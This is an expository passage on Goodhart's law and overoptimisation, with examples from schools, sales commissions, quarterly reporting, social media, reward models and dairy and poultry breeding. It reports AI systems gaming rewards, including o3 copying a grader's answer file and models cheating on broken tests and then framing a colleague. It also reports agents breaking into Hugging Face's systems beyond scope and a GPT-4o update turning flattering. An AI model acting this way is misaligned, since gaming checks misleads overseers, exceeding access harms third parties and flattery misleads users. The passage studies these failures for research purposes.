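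Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a school has 12 spare hours a week to divide between reading and writing. Each hour of reading adds 3 marks to the test score and each hour of writing adds 1, but the effects on what children actually learn are the other way round. Each possible timetable is a point on a graph, with reading hours on the horizontal axis and writing hours on the vertical axis. The score rises fastest in the direction that adds three hours of reading for each hour of writing, and learning rises too. Once all 12 hours are used, the school has reached the boundary of the possible timetables. It can then raise the score only by moving along that boundary, replacing writing with reading.

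| Timetable | Reading | Writing | Score (M) | Learning (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Just full | 9 hours | 3 hours | 30 | 18 |
| Highest score | 12 hours | 0 hours | 36 | 12 |

Hitting a wall does not always hurt the goal. If an hour of reading were worth 3 to the children and an hour of writing 2, sliding along the same wall would raise learning from 33 to 36. The goal can fall only if the angle between the measure and the goal is larger than the angle between the measure and a line at right angles to the wall. The second angle is about 27 degrees here. The measure and the goal are 53 degrees apart in the table, but only 15 degrees apart in the example above.

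A program in a complicated world hits many walls. Each time it changes direction, the measure rises more slowly for the distance travelled, and the goal is more likely to start falling. This explains why a fall becomes more likely as pressure increases but never becomes certain. Karwowski and colleagues found that programs that planned less far ahead overoptimised less severely. They also show that someone who knows the largest possible angle between the measure and the goal can avoid a fall by stopping early, though this has a drawback.

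### Larger rewards

Companies often put pressure on salespeople by paying a higher commission rate as they sell more. In a study published in 2014, the management researcher Ian Larkin examined such a scheme at a large company that sold software to other businesses. The rate depended on how much a salesperson sold in a quarter, so the same deal could earn them much more in one quarter than in the next.

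Suppose the commission rate is 5% on the first £1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% after that. A salesperson who has already sold £1 million is negotiating a deal worth £200,000. The commission is £30,000 if the customer signs now, but £10,000 if the customer signs early next quarter, when the count restarts at zero. The salesperson therefore offers a 10% discount for signing now and earns £27,000, which is £17,000 more than by waiting. The company receives £20,000 less for the software and pays £17,000 more in commission to bring the sale forward by a few weeks. A salesperson having a poor quarter has the opposite incentive, to delay deals until a better one.

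Larkin found that salespeople were skilled at timing deals in this way. They agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them most, and the mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin also checked whether the company was deliberately charging different customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

The damage came largely from the shape of the reward. A flat 10% commission could cost the company just as much overall, but it would give salespeople no reason to care which quarter a deal closed in. Similarly, if a small charge for every minute of waiting replaced the fine for late patients, a hospital could pay the same total, but its staff would have no special reason to hurry a patient out at three hours and 55 minutes. So "larger rewards" can mean a larger total or a steeper jump at one point, and Larkin's evidence is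 about steepness. It doesn't show whether the company would have sold more or less under a flatter scheme, since the steep one may have motivated people to work harder or attracted better salespeople.

### More able optimisers

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more able programs overoptimise more. They gave programs a flawed reward in several simulated settings and varied the programs' size, their training time, how finely they could control their actions and how clearly they could observe their surroundings. More able programs often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

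The change was sometimes abrupt. In one simulation, a program drove a car joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the program was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller programs merged into the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car before it joined, because merging slowed everyone else down. If merging would bring all 20 cars down to 50 km/h, and stopping lets the other 19 travel at 60, stopping raises the average from 50 to 57, even though one car never arrives. Someone who had tested only the smaller programs would have had no warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold among language models in one coding environment. Models visibly gamed the tests only at sizes where researchers' probing showed that the models could predict what the tests would accept.

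Other experiments found no such effect, or the opposite one. Gao and colleagues compared two chatbots, one five times as large as the other. The larger one gave better answers to begin with and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between measure and goal was nearly identical. They warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle more than one kind of input, found that larger models gamed their rewards less. The lowest rate, from the largest model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

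The result can also depend on the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models of four sizes. The models learnt from the verdicts of a judge, another language model that compared pairs of stories. Some judges gave a verdict at once, and others reasoned first. A larger model trained on Reddit users' votes scored the stories as a stand-in for the real goal. Under judges that answered at once, larger writing models produced better stories. Under judges that reasoned first, the largest writing model reached the highest peak but also started to decline soonest, after about 130 training steps. The next largest peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest at about 460, near the end of the run.

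The judges that reasoned first were more accurate when they compared stories written by people. But in seven out of eight matched comparisons, writers trained by judges that did not reason first reached a higher peak rating from the model that stood in for the goal. A more accurate measure can therefore become the worse of two once somebody optimises for it. This result depends on trusting that model's ratings. In one run, 94% of the stories from the writer's top-rated stage opened with the same line, and few readers would consider that repetition a sign of quality. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare some of the best stories from each side, neither side clearly won.

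Greater ability probably has mixed effects because it makes both honest work and gaming easier. A teacher who could raise scores through 40 hours of good teaching or 10 hours of drilling would have less reason to drill if good teaching took only 5 hours. Whether a more able optimiser does more harm depends on whether ability helps gaming more than honest work, and on how much the optimiser cares about the difference between them.

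### Gaming in recent AI models

Machine-learning researchers call gaming by an AI system reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office and programming tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. One task was to search a large log for certain records, which took about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead looked around the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading program, and copied them in two steps. Harder versions of the tasks took more work to do honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged.

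| Model | Tasks solved | Gaming, standard tasks | Gaming, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, share a design and early training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which pushes a model much harder towards a high score. R1-Zero gamed the tasks more than 20 times as often as V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But within each of the four companies Thaman studied, the models whose training relied more on reinforcement learning gamed the tasks more.

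Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 gamed the standard tasks, so ability alone does not determine how often a model games tasks. All 13 models gamed more when honest work became harder, as one would expect if they were weighing the effort of gaming against that of honest work. These rates may not apply to the much more capable models released since.

Experiments in simpler settings suggest that more reinforcement learning does not fix the problem by itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Training reliably raised the reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

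The damage can also spread beyond the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that correct code would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learnt to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. These models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one testing whether they would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learnt to cheat showed no such change. Most of the harm did not spread when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, which suggests that the spread depends partly on what the model takes cheating to mean. Jose and Stastny designed the problems to produce cheating, so their results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

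### Are narrow measures to blame?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that recent failures of this kind happen because developers train AI models relentlessly on imperfect numbers, not because the models are too advanced. These numbers include user approval, engagement and the share of simple tasks completed, and he calls the result "distorted intelligence". His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while pursuing a task, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their reasoning log contained an acknowledgement that this was outside the intended scope, followed by "task impossible, peers doing it". Acemoglu also suspects that retraining a whole general-purpose model for each new task distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can be sure. He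 recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined areas such as legal work.

Thaman's comparison of the DeepSeek models supports the first part of this argument, and the spread of bad behaviour that Jose and Stastny found fits the second. But it is hard to separate bad targets from advanced abilities as cleanly as Acemoglu does, because the dangerous results required both a flawed target and the ability to exploit it. An agent that could not break into another company's systems would have failed at its task harmlessly, whatever its developers had rewarded. Similarly, the smaller programs in the motorway simulation merged because they had not found anything better.

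Confining a model to one area also gives limited protection against gaming. The model in *Better Call Reward* did only legal reasoning, yet it learnt to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Its measure was simple but still easy to game.

Acemoglu's call for measures that are harder to game has better support. Thaman repeated the tests on the same models, but protected the grading files, limited which other files the models could read and checked each step of their work. The share of runs with gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

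## How fast the incentive loop runs

When an education ministry tests children every month instead of every year, schools get twelve chances a year to see what raised their scores and adjust their teaching.

How much this matters depends on the **correction time**, the time people take to notice harm to the goal and change the measure. The harm has to show up somewhere other than the score, somebody has to look there, and officials have to agree on a better measure. This usually takes longer than one turn of the loop. Texas tested pupils every year, but the lower earnings of some weaker pupils only became visible when they were 25, about ten years after they entered high school.

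The argument that faster loops do more damage depends on this delay. Each turn of the loop pushes the measure a little further, so if nobody corrects the loop during the delay, a faster one will go further past the point where pushing the measure starts to harm the goal.

### Counting cycles before a review

Suppose schools adjust their teaching after every test, and each adjustment adds 20 points to the score. The early gains are mostly real, but gaming accounts for more and more of the later ones. After n cycles the score has risen by 20n, the discrepancy is n², and the change in learning is

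G = 20n − n²

The first cycle adds 19 points of learning, the tenth adds only one, and the eleventh takes one away. Once a year, the ministry compares the score with what children have learnt.

| Cycle time | Cycles before the review | Score (M) | Learning (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Three months | 4 | 80 | 64 |
| One month | 12 | 240 | 96 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 520 | −156 |
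| One week | 52 | 1,040 | −1,664 |

More frequent testing helps up to a point. Monthly tests produce much more learning than yearly ones, although they go slightly past the peak of 100. Weekly tests badly harm learning, but the scores don't show it.

A review after ten cycles would come at the peak, however long each cycle lasted. The result depends on the ratio of correction time to cycle time, which is the number of cycles that run before anyone steps in. Weekly tests reviewed every ten weeks reach the same peak of 100 points as yearly tests reviewed every ten years, but much sooner. If the ministry introduced a new test at each review, and each new test led to another 100 points of learning, the weekly loop would add 500 points in a year. The real gain would be smaller, since schools would run out of easy improvements, but a fast loop can still be better than a slow one if reviews are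 frequent enough.

The example also assumes that schools change as much after each weekly test as after each monthly one. If each weekly adjustment were only 12/52 as large, the schools would end the year at 96 whether they were tested weekly or monthly. Faster testing does extra harm only if it leads schools to make more changes in total before the review, and so to optimise harder for the measure. Schools are limited by how many lessons teachers can rewrite in a week, but a computer program can complete thousands of cycles before anyone reads a report on the first.

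*In Defense of Slow Feedback Loops*, an essay about software testing, gives two reasons to expect a faster loop to produce more changes. First, people have to check whether each change raised the measure, so quicker checks let them find more changes that do, including harmful ones. Second, many harmful tricks raise the measure only slightly, and a team that sees one figure a week cannot tell which of the week's changes was responsible.

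The essay's example is the unit test, which checks a small piece of code almost instantly. Programmers can make such tests faster by replacing the rest of the system with simple stand-ins, but passing is then weaker evidence that the whole program works. Slower tests that run several parts together are more frustrating to use but harder to satisfy with bad software. The essay calls its argument "mostly speculation" and notes that people can game slow loops too. For example, a team that sees its list of faults once a week could keep the list short by writing hardly any new code.

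Another weakness of the second reason is that quick measures usually rest on less evidence. Suppose a school replaces a 25-question test every Friday with five questions a day. Teachers can match each score to one day's lessons, but the chance error in a percentage score is more than twice as large, so small effects are harder to detect. A website with millions of visitors can measure tiny effects within hours, so the argument applies better to websites than to schools.

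### Results that arrive too late to count

The length of a feedback cycle limits which measures it can use, because a weekly loop can use only results that are available within a week. A ministry may care a great deal about whether children will still read for pleasure at 20, but that result cannot affect next week's lesson plan.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that measures tend to favour the short term because clicks and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than long-term trends, which have many causes. An investigative article may take months to research and change how readers understand an issue, but a count of clicks doesn't measure that change. They also cite the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated sales of extra products to existing customers as a sign of lasting relationships. Employees opened 3.5 million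 deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. The sales figures arrived quickly, before the loss of trust, but the bank had also put its employees under intense pressure, so the case doesn't show how much of the misconduct was due to fast feedback and how much to strong pressure.

Quick results from website experiments can mislead. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment on the search engine Bing in which a fault gave some users very poor search results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Anyone who judged the change by those figures would have kept the fault. Kohavi and colleagues recommended measuring how often people came back.

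The music service Pandora ran a much longer experiment, which Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov reported in 2018. The company randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, which heard different numbers of advertisements for 21 months. More advertising reduced listening, and the long-run effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown. Suppose extra advertising raises revenue per hour by 2%, but cuts listening by 1% in the first month and by 3% in the long run. A manager who stops the experiment after a month will report that the extra advertising raises revenue by about 1%, when in the long run it lowers revenue by about 1%.

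In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google found a similar delay. They showed two groups of users different advertisements for several weeks, then showed both groups the same ones and compared how often each group clicked. People who had seen many poor advertisements had gradually learned to ignore them. Google then halved the amount of advertising in its mobile search results, expecting to earn more in the long run.

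These experiments show how late the harm can appear. They don't show that faster loops do more harm, because they varied how long people saw the advertisements, not how often the companies adjusted anything. They also suggest a way to shorten the correction time. Pandora learnt that the long-run effect is three times the first month's, so it could multiply the result of its next month-long test by three. That should work for modest changes to the advertising, but less reliably for changes unlike any it has tested.

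### When a program changes its users

The content recommender that El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated involves a different kind of delay, because the user's preferences change while the program is learning about them. Each item is a number on a scale, and the program adjusts by steps that shrink over time. What the user wants at any moment is

current preference = (a × original preference + sum of items shown) ÷ (a + number of items shown)

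The number a measures how firmly the user holds the original preference. The designers tested the program assuming that a was 50, but for the real user it was 5. After 50 items, the original preference still had a weight of one half in the test, but only one eleventh for the real user. Because of this one mistake, the version that won the test was more than 50 times worse than the best one available.

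The discrepancies between test and reality appeared to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that this happens more widely when a program and its users influence each other, because such feedback can produce heavy tails in financial markets and networks. If so, choosing the version with the best test score becomes riskier, though they call this part of their discussion somewhat speculative.

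The simulation does not vary the speed of the loop. Every version of the program shows 100 items and adjusts after each one, and the versions differ only in the size of their adjustments. The best version made larger adjustments than the one that won the test, so the result does not support adjusting more cautiously. It does suggest why designers should look at users early. After five items, half of the real user's preference came from the program, and after 50 items, ten elevenths did.

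### Fast feedback about the goal

Fast feedback is useful when it concerns the goal itself. A hospital that reviews its deaths every week can stop a dangerous operation months before one that reviews them every year. The London hospital that suspended its transplants after two runs of bad results could do so only because it was monitoring them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a machine that raises some attributes of the world at the expense of others. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and then keeps the measure, replaces it or switches the machine off. They prove that these checks do not help on their own. Between two checks, the machine might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the measure, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

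They therefore assume that the machine reduces an omitted attribute only to free up budget for the measured ones. The person then includes in the measure whichever attributes currently do the most good per unit of budget. Small increases in the measure now always help the goal, because they move budget to where it does more good. As conditions change, other attributes may come to do more good per unit of budget, and the person updates the measure.

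In the content recommender example, revenue, quality, diversity and well-being start at 2, 3, 6 and 6, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Raising revenue from 2 to 3 adds 5 to this sum, while raising well-being from 6 to 7 would add 13, so the person starts by measuring revenue and quality. The table assumes that these two rise until they are equal and then keep rising together, while the other two fall together.

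| Revenue, quality | Diversity, well-being | Measure (M) | Total (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 3.7, 3.7 | 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6 | 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |

With every attribute at 5, the total is at its maximum and the person should stop the machine. If they don't check until 6, the total has fallen by half a point, and by 7 it is lower than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the machine improves the total between reviews if the distance it can travel in that time is short enough for the current measure to remain reliable. A machine that works twice as fast therefore needs reviews twice as often, the same condition as in the ministry's example.

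Even the latest reviewer can recover the lost value in this model. With diversity and well-being down to 1, those two do the most good per unit of budget, and measuring them instead would bring the total back to 20. In practice, some harm is permanent, as when patients lost their sight while an English eye clinic met its target for new appointments. The result also requires the person to observe every attribute, including the omitted ones, and to know how much each is worth. Updating the measure every day would not help someone who looked only at revenue.

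They also prove that repeated updating leads to the best possible outcome if the machine can leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged. They expect such a machine to be hard to build, since there are many of these attributes and some are unknown.

### Quarterly accounts and investment

An ideal test of speed's effect would shorten the cycle without changing the reward, the measure or the reviews. Apart from animal breeding, company accounts probably come closest, because regulators have repeatedly changed how often companies must publish them.

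Suppose a new machine costs a company $1 million of profit in each of its first two quarters, then adds $1 million in the third and $3 million in the fourth. A yearly report shows a gain of $2 million. Quarterly reports show two losses before any gain, and investors who cannot see the reason may blame poor management and sell their shares. A manager who worries about the share price over the next few months may not buy the machine.

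This can happen even when investors are not fooled. If they expect managers to neglect long-term projects, they will mark the shares down in advance, but a manager who invests properly will still be punished for the weak early results. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly and both end up worse off.

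Kraft and colleagues tested the idea on American companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, required yearly accounts from 1934, half-yearly accounts from 1955 and quarterly accounts from 1970. In 1962 the American Stock Exchange began pressing its companies to report quarterly, which many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had already done for decades. The researchers could therefore match companies that had to start reporting more often, 545 cases in all, with companies of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly.

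Before the change, investment moved in parallel in the two groups. Afterwards, the companies that had to report more often invested less in buildings and equipment each year than the comparison group, by 1.5 to 1.9% of their total assets. The gap lasted at least five years.

The findings of Kraft and colleagues suggest that managers cut investment because of short-term thinking, not because more frequent reports stopped them from wasting money. Companies that cut waste should get more out of what they own, but in these companies productivity and sales growth declined. The drop in investment was also concentrated in industries where investment takes longer to pay off, and there was no similar drop in assets that pay off quickly, such as inventory.

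The rules changed how often companies reported without changing managers' pay, so this study separates the speed of feedback from the size of the reward better than most. But the measure also changed, because three months' profit leaves out more of an investment's benefits than a year's profit does. The study is therefore stronger evidence that fast loops favour quick results than that people game a fixed measure more with each cycle. Quarterly targets also encourage gaming. According to a Cato Institute article (2020), the shoe company Caleres once met its quarterly estimate partly by assuming an unrealistically high return on its pension fund.

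In Britain, by contrast, Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no decline in investment among companies that had to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports under a European directive of 2004. They also found no significant change when Britain dropped the requirement in 2014. But 94% of the companies that had to start issuing the statements described their business in words, without quarterly sales or earnings. The statements therefore gave most managers no quarterly number to aim at, so the British result hardly contradicts the American one. Another study that Kraft and colleagues cite found that companies in the European Union manipulated their activities more to meet quarterly earnings targets after the directive.

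Davis, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of speed more cleanly. They varied how often participants acting as managers had to report while making investment decisions. Frequent reporting made the participants modestly more short-termist. It also did not prevent the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent, although its supporters expect this benefit. When participants could announce their plans without being bound by them, overinvestment fell, but only under infrequent reporting. This is the most direct evidence here that speed alone can do harm, though the participants were not running real companies.

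There is also a case for frequent reports. *Does More Frequent Financial Reporting Bring the Future Forward?*, from the American Accounting Association, summarises a study of US companies from 1954 to 1972, in which share prices reflected future earnings better when companies reported more often. The improvement was greatest for companies with seasonal sales or unstable earnings, for which a yearly figure is a poorer guide to the future. Hwa Young Kim's doctoral dissertation shows that, in theory, less frequent reporting can even make managers more short-termist. If the reports contain enough error, publishing fewer of them leads to more trading by people with private information, which can increase the pressure on managers. More frequent reporting can give investors better information about a company while making its managers more reluctant to invest.

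The United States still requires quarterly reports, but in May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead. A company could opt in each year by ticking a box on its annual report, and would then file one half-yearly form in place of three quarterly ones (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

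The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought it overstated the benefits of less frequent reporting and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts it, researchers will be able to compare companies that choose half-yearly reports with those that don't. This evidence will be weaker than what Kraft and colleagues had, because companies that plan large long-term investments may be more likely to choose half-yearly reports, and those companies would have invested more anyway.

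### Likes, outrage and engagement

Social media is one of the fastest incentive loops that ordinary people encounter. Someone posts a comment, likes arrive within minutes, and the person can adjust their next comment in response. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues studied this loop in 2021 using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When people's outraged tweets attracted more likes and shares, they tended to express more outrage the next day. A doubling of this feedback was associated with a 2 to 3% increase in outrage. In experiments on simulated social networks, participants also learnt to choose outraged posts when those posts earned more likes.

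The effect of a single turn of the loop is small, and the study doesn't establish how far it builds up over hundreds of turns. Outrage also isn't always harmful, since it can draw attention to real wrongdoing. Brady and colleagues varied how many likes people received, not how soon, so their results concern the strength of the reward. To isolate speed, an experimenter would have to deliver the same number of likes to one group after a minute and to another after a week.

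Platforms also run a loop when they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. In 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to judge tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and the latest tweets from people they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest tweets. Hostility towards the opposing political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the latest tweets.

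Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose overall, but not the political tweets it chose, which also made them feel worse about the other political side. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general but a poor one for politics. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more tweets they already agreed with.

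The audit compares ranking by engagement with showing the newest tweets. This tests the choice of target but does not show what speed contributes, because an algorithm that updated its predictions once a month might choose much the same tweets. The audit also measured users' reactions at the time, so it would have missed any harm that takes years to appear.

### Replacing the reward model

Chatbot developers can speed up the correction of the measure as well as the incentive loop. They train the chatbot against a reward model, ask people to compare its new answers, and use those comparisons to train a better reward model for the next round. If the chatbot has learned to write long answers because the first reward model overrates them, people will now be comparing long answers with one another and can mark down the padded ones. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they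 did this about once a week and that it improved both their data and their models.

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi examined the method more closely in 2025, using a fixed model in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences, but so did the gains in quality. This is roughly what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

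The results depended on where each round began. Restarting from the original chatbot was reliable, but it limited how far the chatbot could improve. Chatbots trained from other starting points, such as the previous round's chatbot, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better measure.

Each round brings new comparisons as well as a new reward model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed. Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation even when the reward model stays fixed during the chatbot's training. A cleaner test would compare two rounds with ten, keeping the total number of comparisons and the chatbot's total amount of training the same.

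Frequent updates can also introduce new errors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a quick signal of approval. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI later said that the ratings had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Tests before the release, including a trial with a small number of users, had looked good. Users could see the flattery, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The correction would probably have taken much longer if the harm had been slower to appear, for example if people had made worse decisions after months of agreeable advice.

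## Animal breeding: one trait, several traits and a faster cycle

Dairy farmers spent decades breeding cows mainly for one trait, milk yield. They later began selecting for several traits at once, and from about 2009 they could use a DNA test to choose animals much younger, which shortened the time between generations. Their experience is therefore relevant to all three claims about Goodhart's law. Their records also cover millions of animals, which cannot game the target because they are unaware of it.

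### How selecting for one trait changes others

If a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, the next generation will differ in other ways too. Breeders call this a **correlated response**. It happens because one gene can affect several traits, and because genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to a calf together. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, a review with over 100 references on such effects, give the standard formula:

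correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × s

Here i is how far the chosen parents are above average in the selected trait, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). A trait's **heritability** is the share of its variation among animals that comes from their genes, and h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same genes influence both traits. The last term, s, is the standard deviation of the unselected trait.

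Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1,000 kg, and breeders choose cows that are one standard deviation above average. The next generation will give 250 kg more milk (0.25 × 1,000). Suppose also that the time a cow takes to get pregnant again after calving has a heritability of 0.04, a standard deviation of 50 days and a genetic correlation of 0.4 with milk yield. The next generation will take two days longer to get pregnant again (1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 50, where 0.5 and 0.2 are the square roots of the heritabilities). If nothing else changes, ten generations will add 2,500 kg of milk and 20 days.

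A farmer who compared cows within a herd could easily miss that breeding for milk yield delays pregnancy. Genes contribute only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.04, to the correlation between a cow's milk yield and its delay in getting pregnant. Good feeding may offset this by making cows give more milk and conceive sooner. If the environmental influences on the two traits have a correlation of just −0.1, the correlation the farmer sees will be about −0.05. The best milkers will then get pregnant slightly sooner than the rest of the herd, even though breeding from them will make the next generation slower to conceive.

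Rauw and colleagues favour an explanation based on limited resources. A cow that has just calved usually cannot eat enough to cover the milk it produces, so it draws on its body reserves. In one study they cite, cows that gave more than 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points of body condition in early lactation, on a scale from 1 (thin) to 5 (obese), while cows that gave less than 6,000 kg lost 0.38. Rauw and colleagues expect selection to divert resources first from traits outside the breeding goal. This is the same mechanism as in the content recommender, where raising revenue used up the budget for everything the measure omitted.

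### Cows bred for milk

Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of American Holstein dairy cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time they needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of whether selection caused this decline in fertility. The University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected from 1964 and bred another for milk, under the same management. Milk yield rose and fertility fell in the selected line, as they did nationally, but neither changed in the unselected line. Selection for milk therefore lowered fertility, and worse care cannot explain the decline.

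Other experiments are less consistent. Rauw and colleagues cite one in which cows selected for milk took 217 days to get pregnant again and unselected cows took 74, but it compared only 20 animals in its last generation. In another, with 1,056 Jersey cows, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and in a third, with 625 Holsteins, there was no significant difference in the trend. Estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and this delay were all positive but ranged from 0.15 to 0.68.

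The evidence on health is also mixed. Genes for high yield were generally associated with more mastitis (an udder infection), leg problems and ketosis (a disorder caused by a shortage of energy), but with slightly fewer ovarian cysts.

A review cited by Rauw and colleagues found little or no link between milk yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970, but found a link more often in data from after 1975, as yields rose. One would expect this if cows had some spare capacity at first and selection gradually used it up.

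Whether this amounts to overoptimisation depends on the goal. According to USDA (2025), a report from the US Department of Agriculture, each extra day before pregnancy costs $0.75, so 30 days cost a farmer about $23 per lactation. At the report's prices, the extra 5,015 kg of milk is worth about $1,200 after feed costs. The comparison is rough because it leaves out vets' bills and the cost of replacing cows that fail to conceive, but profit almost certainly rose. If the goal is a healthy, fertile cow, selection for milk alone gave a worse result than no selection would have, as the strong form of the law predicts.

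### Fast-growing chickens and crowded hens

Breeders of meat chickens selected even more intensely, almost entirely for body weight at a given age, and chickens reproduce much faster than cows. In one comparison in the review, 9.7% of a commercial strain from 1991 died by 42 days of age, compared with 2.2% of a strain from 1957. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5% of the newer birds and 1.2% of the older ones. The two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap. Rauw and colleagues attribute the greater harm in chickens to stronger selection, fewer selected traits and shorter generations. This fits the claims that faster feedback can make distortion worse and that using several measures can reduce it, but a comparison between species cannot separate these causes.

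When breeding hens for egg production, it can matter a great deal whether the breeder measures individual hens or whole cages. Suppose nine hens share a cage and each lays 250 eggs a year, so the cage's total is 2,250. An aggressive hen replaces one of them, lays 280 eggs and pecks two others to death before they lay any. It is the best layer in the cage, but the total has fallen to 1,780. Selecting individual hens by their egg counts would favour this bird, but selecting whole cages by their totals would not.

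In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens in a shared cage and selected or rejected the whole family.

| Per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the hens died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died. Muir did not select a line by individual output in the same cages, so the experiment does not show how much worse that method would have done. But it suggests that when harm shows up in the group's results, breeders can sometimes prevent it by changing what they measure, without adding a second measure.

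### Weighting many traits

In 1943 the American geneticist Lanoy Hazel showed how to combine measures of several traits into one score, called a **selection index**. To calculate the modern version, breeders predict each animal's genetic merit for every trait, multiply each prediction by what one unit of that trait is worth, and add up the results.

An index works because genetic correlations are rarely perfect. Even if genes for milk tend to reduce fertility, some bulls carry good genes for both. Suppose the genetic correlation between milk and fertility is −0.4 and the breeder can predict both exactly. The table shows the change in one generation, in genetic standard deviations, when the chosen parents are one standard deviation above average on the index.

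| Weight on milk and fertility | Milk | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk only | +1.00 | −0.40 |
| 4 to 1 | +0.97 | −0.16 |
| 2.5 to 1 | +0.92 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

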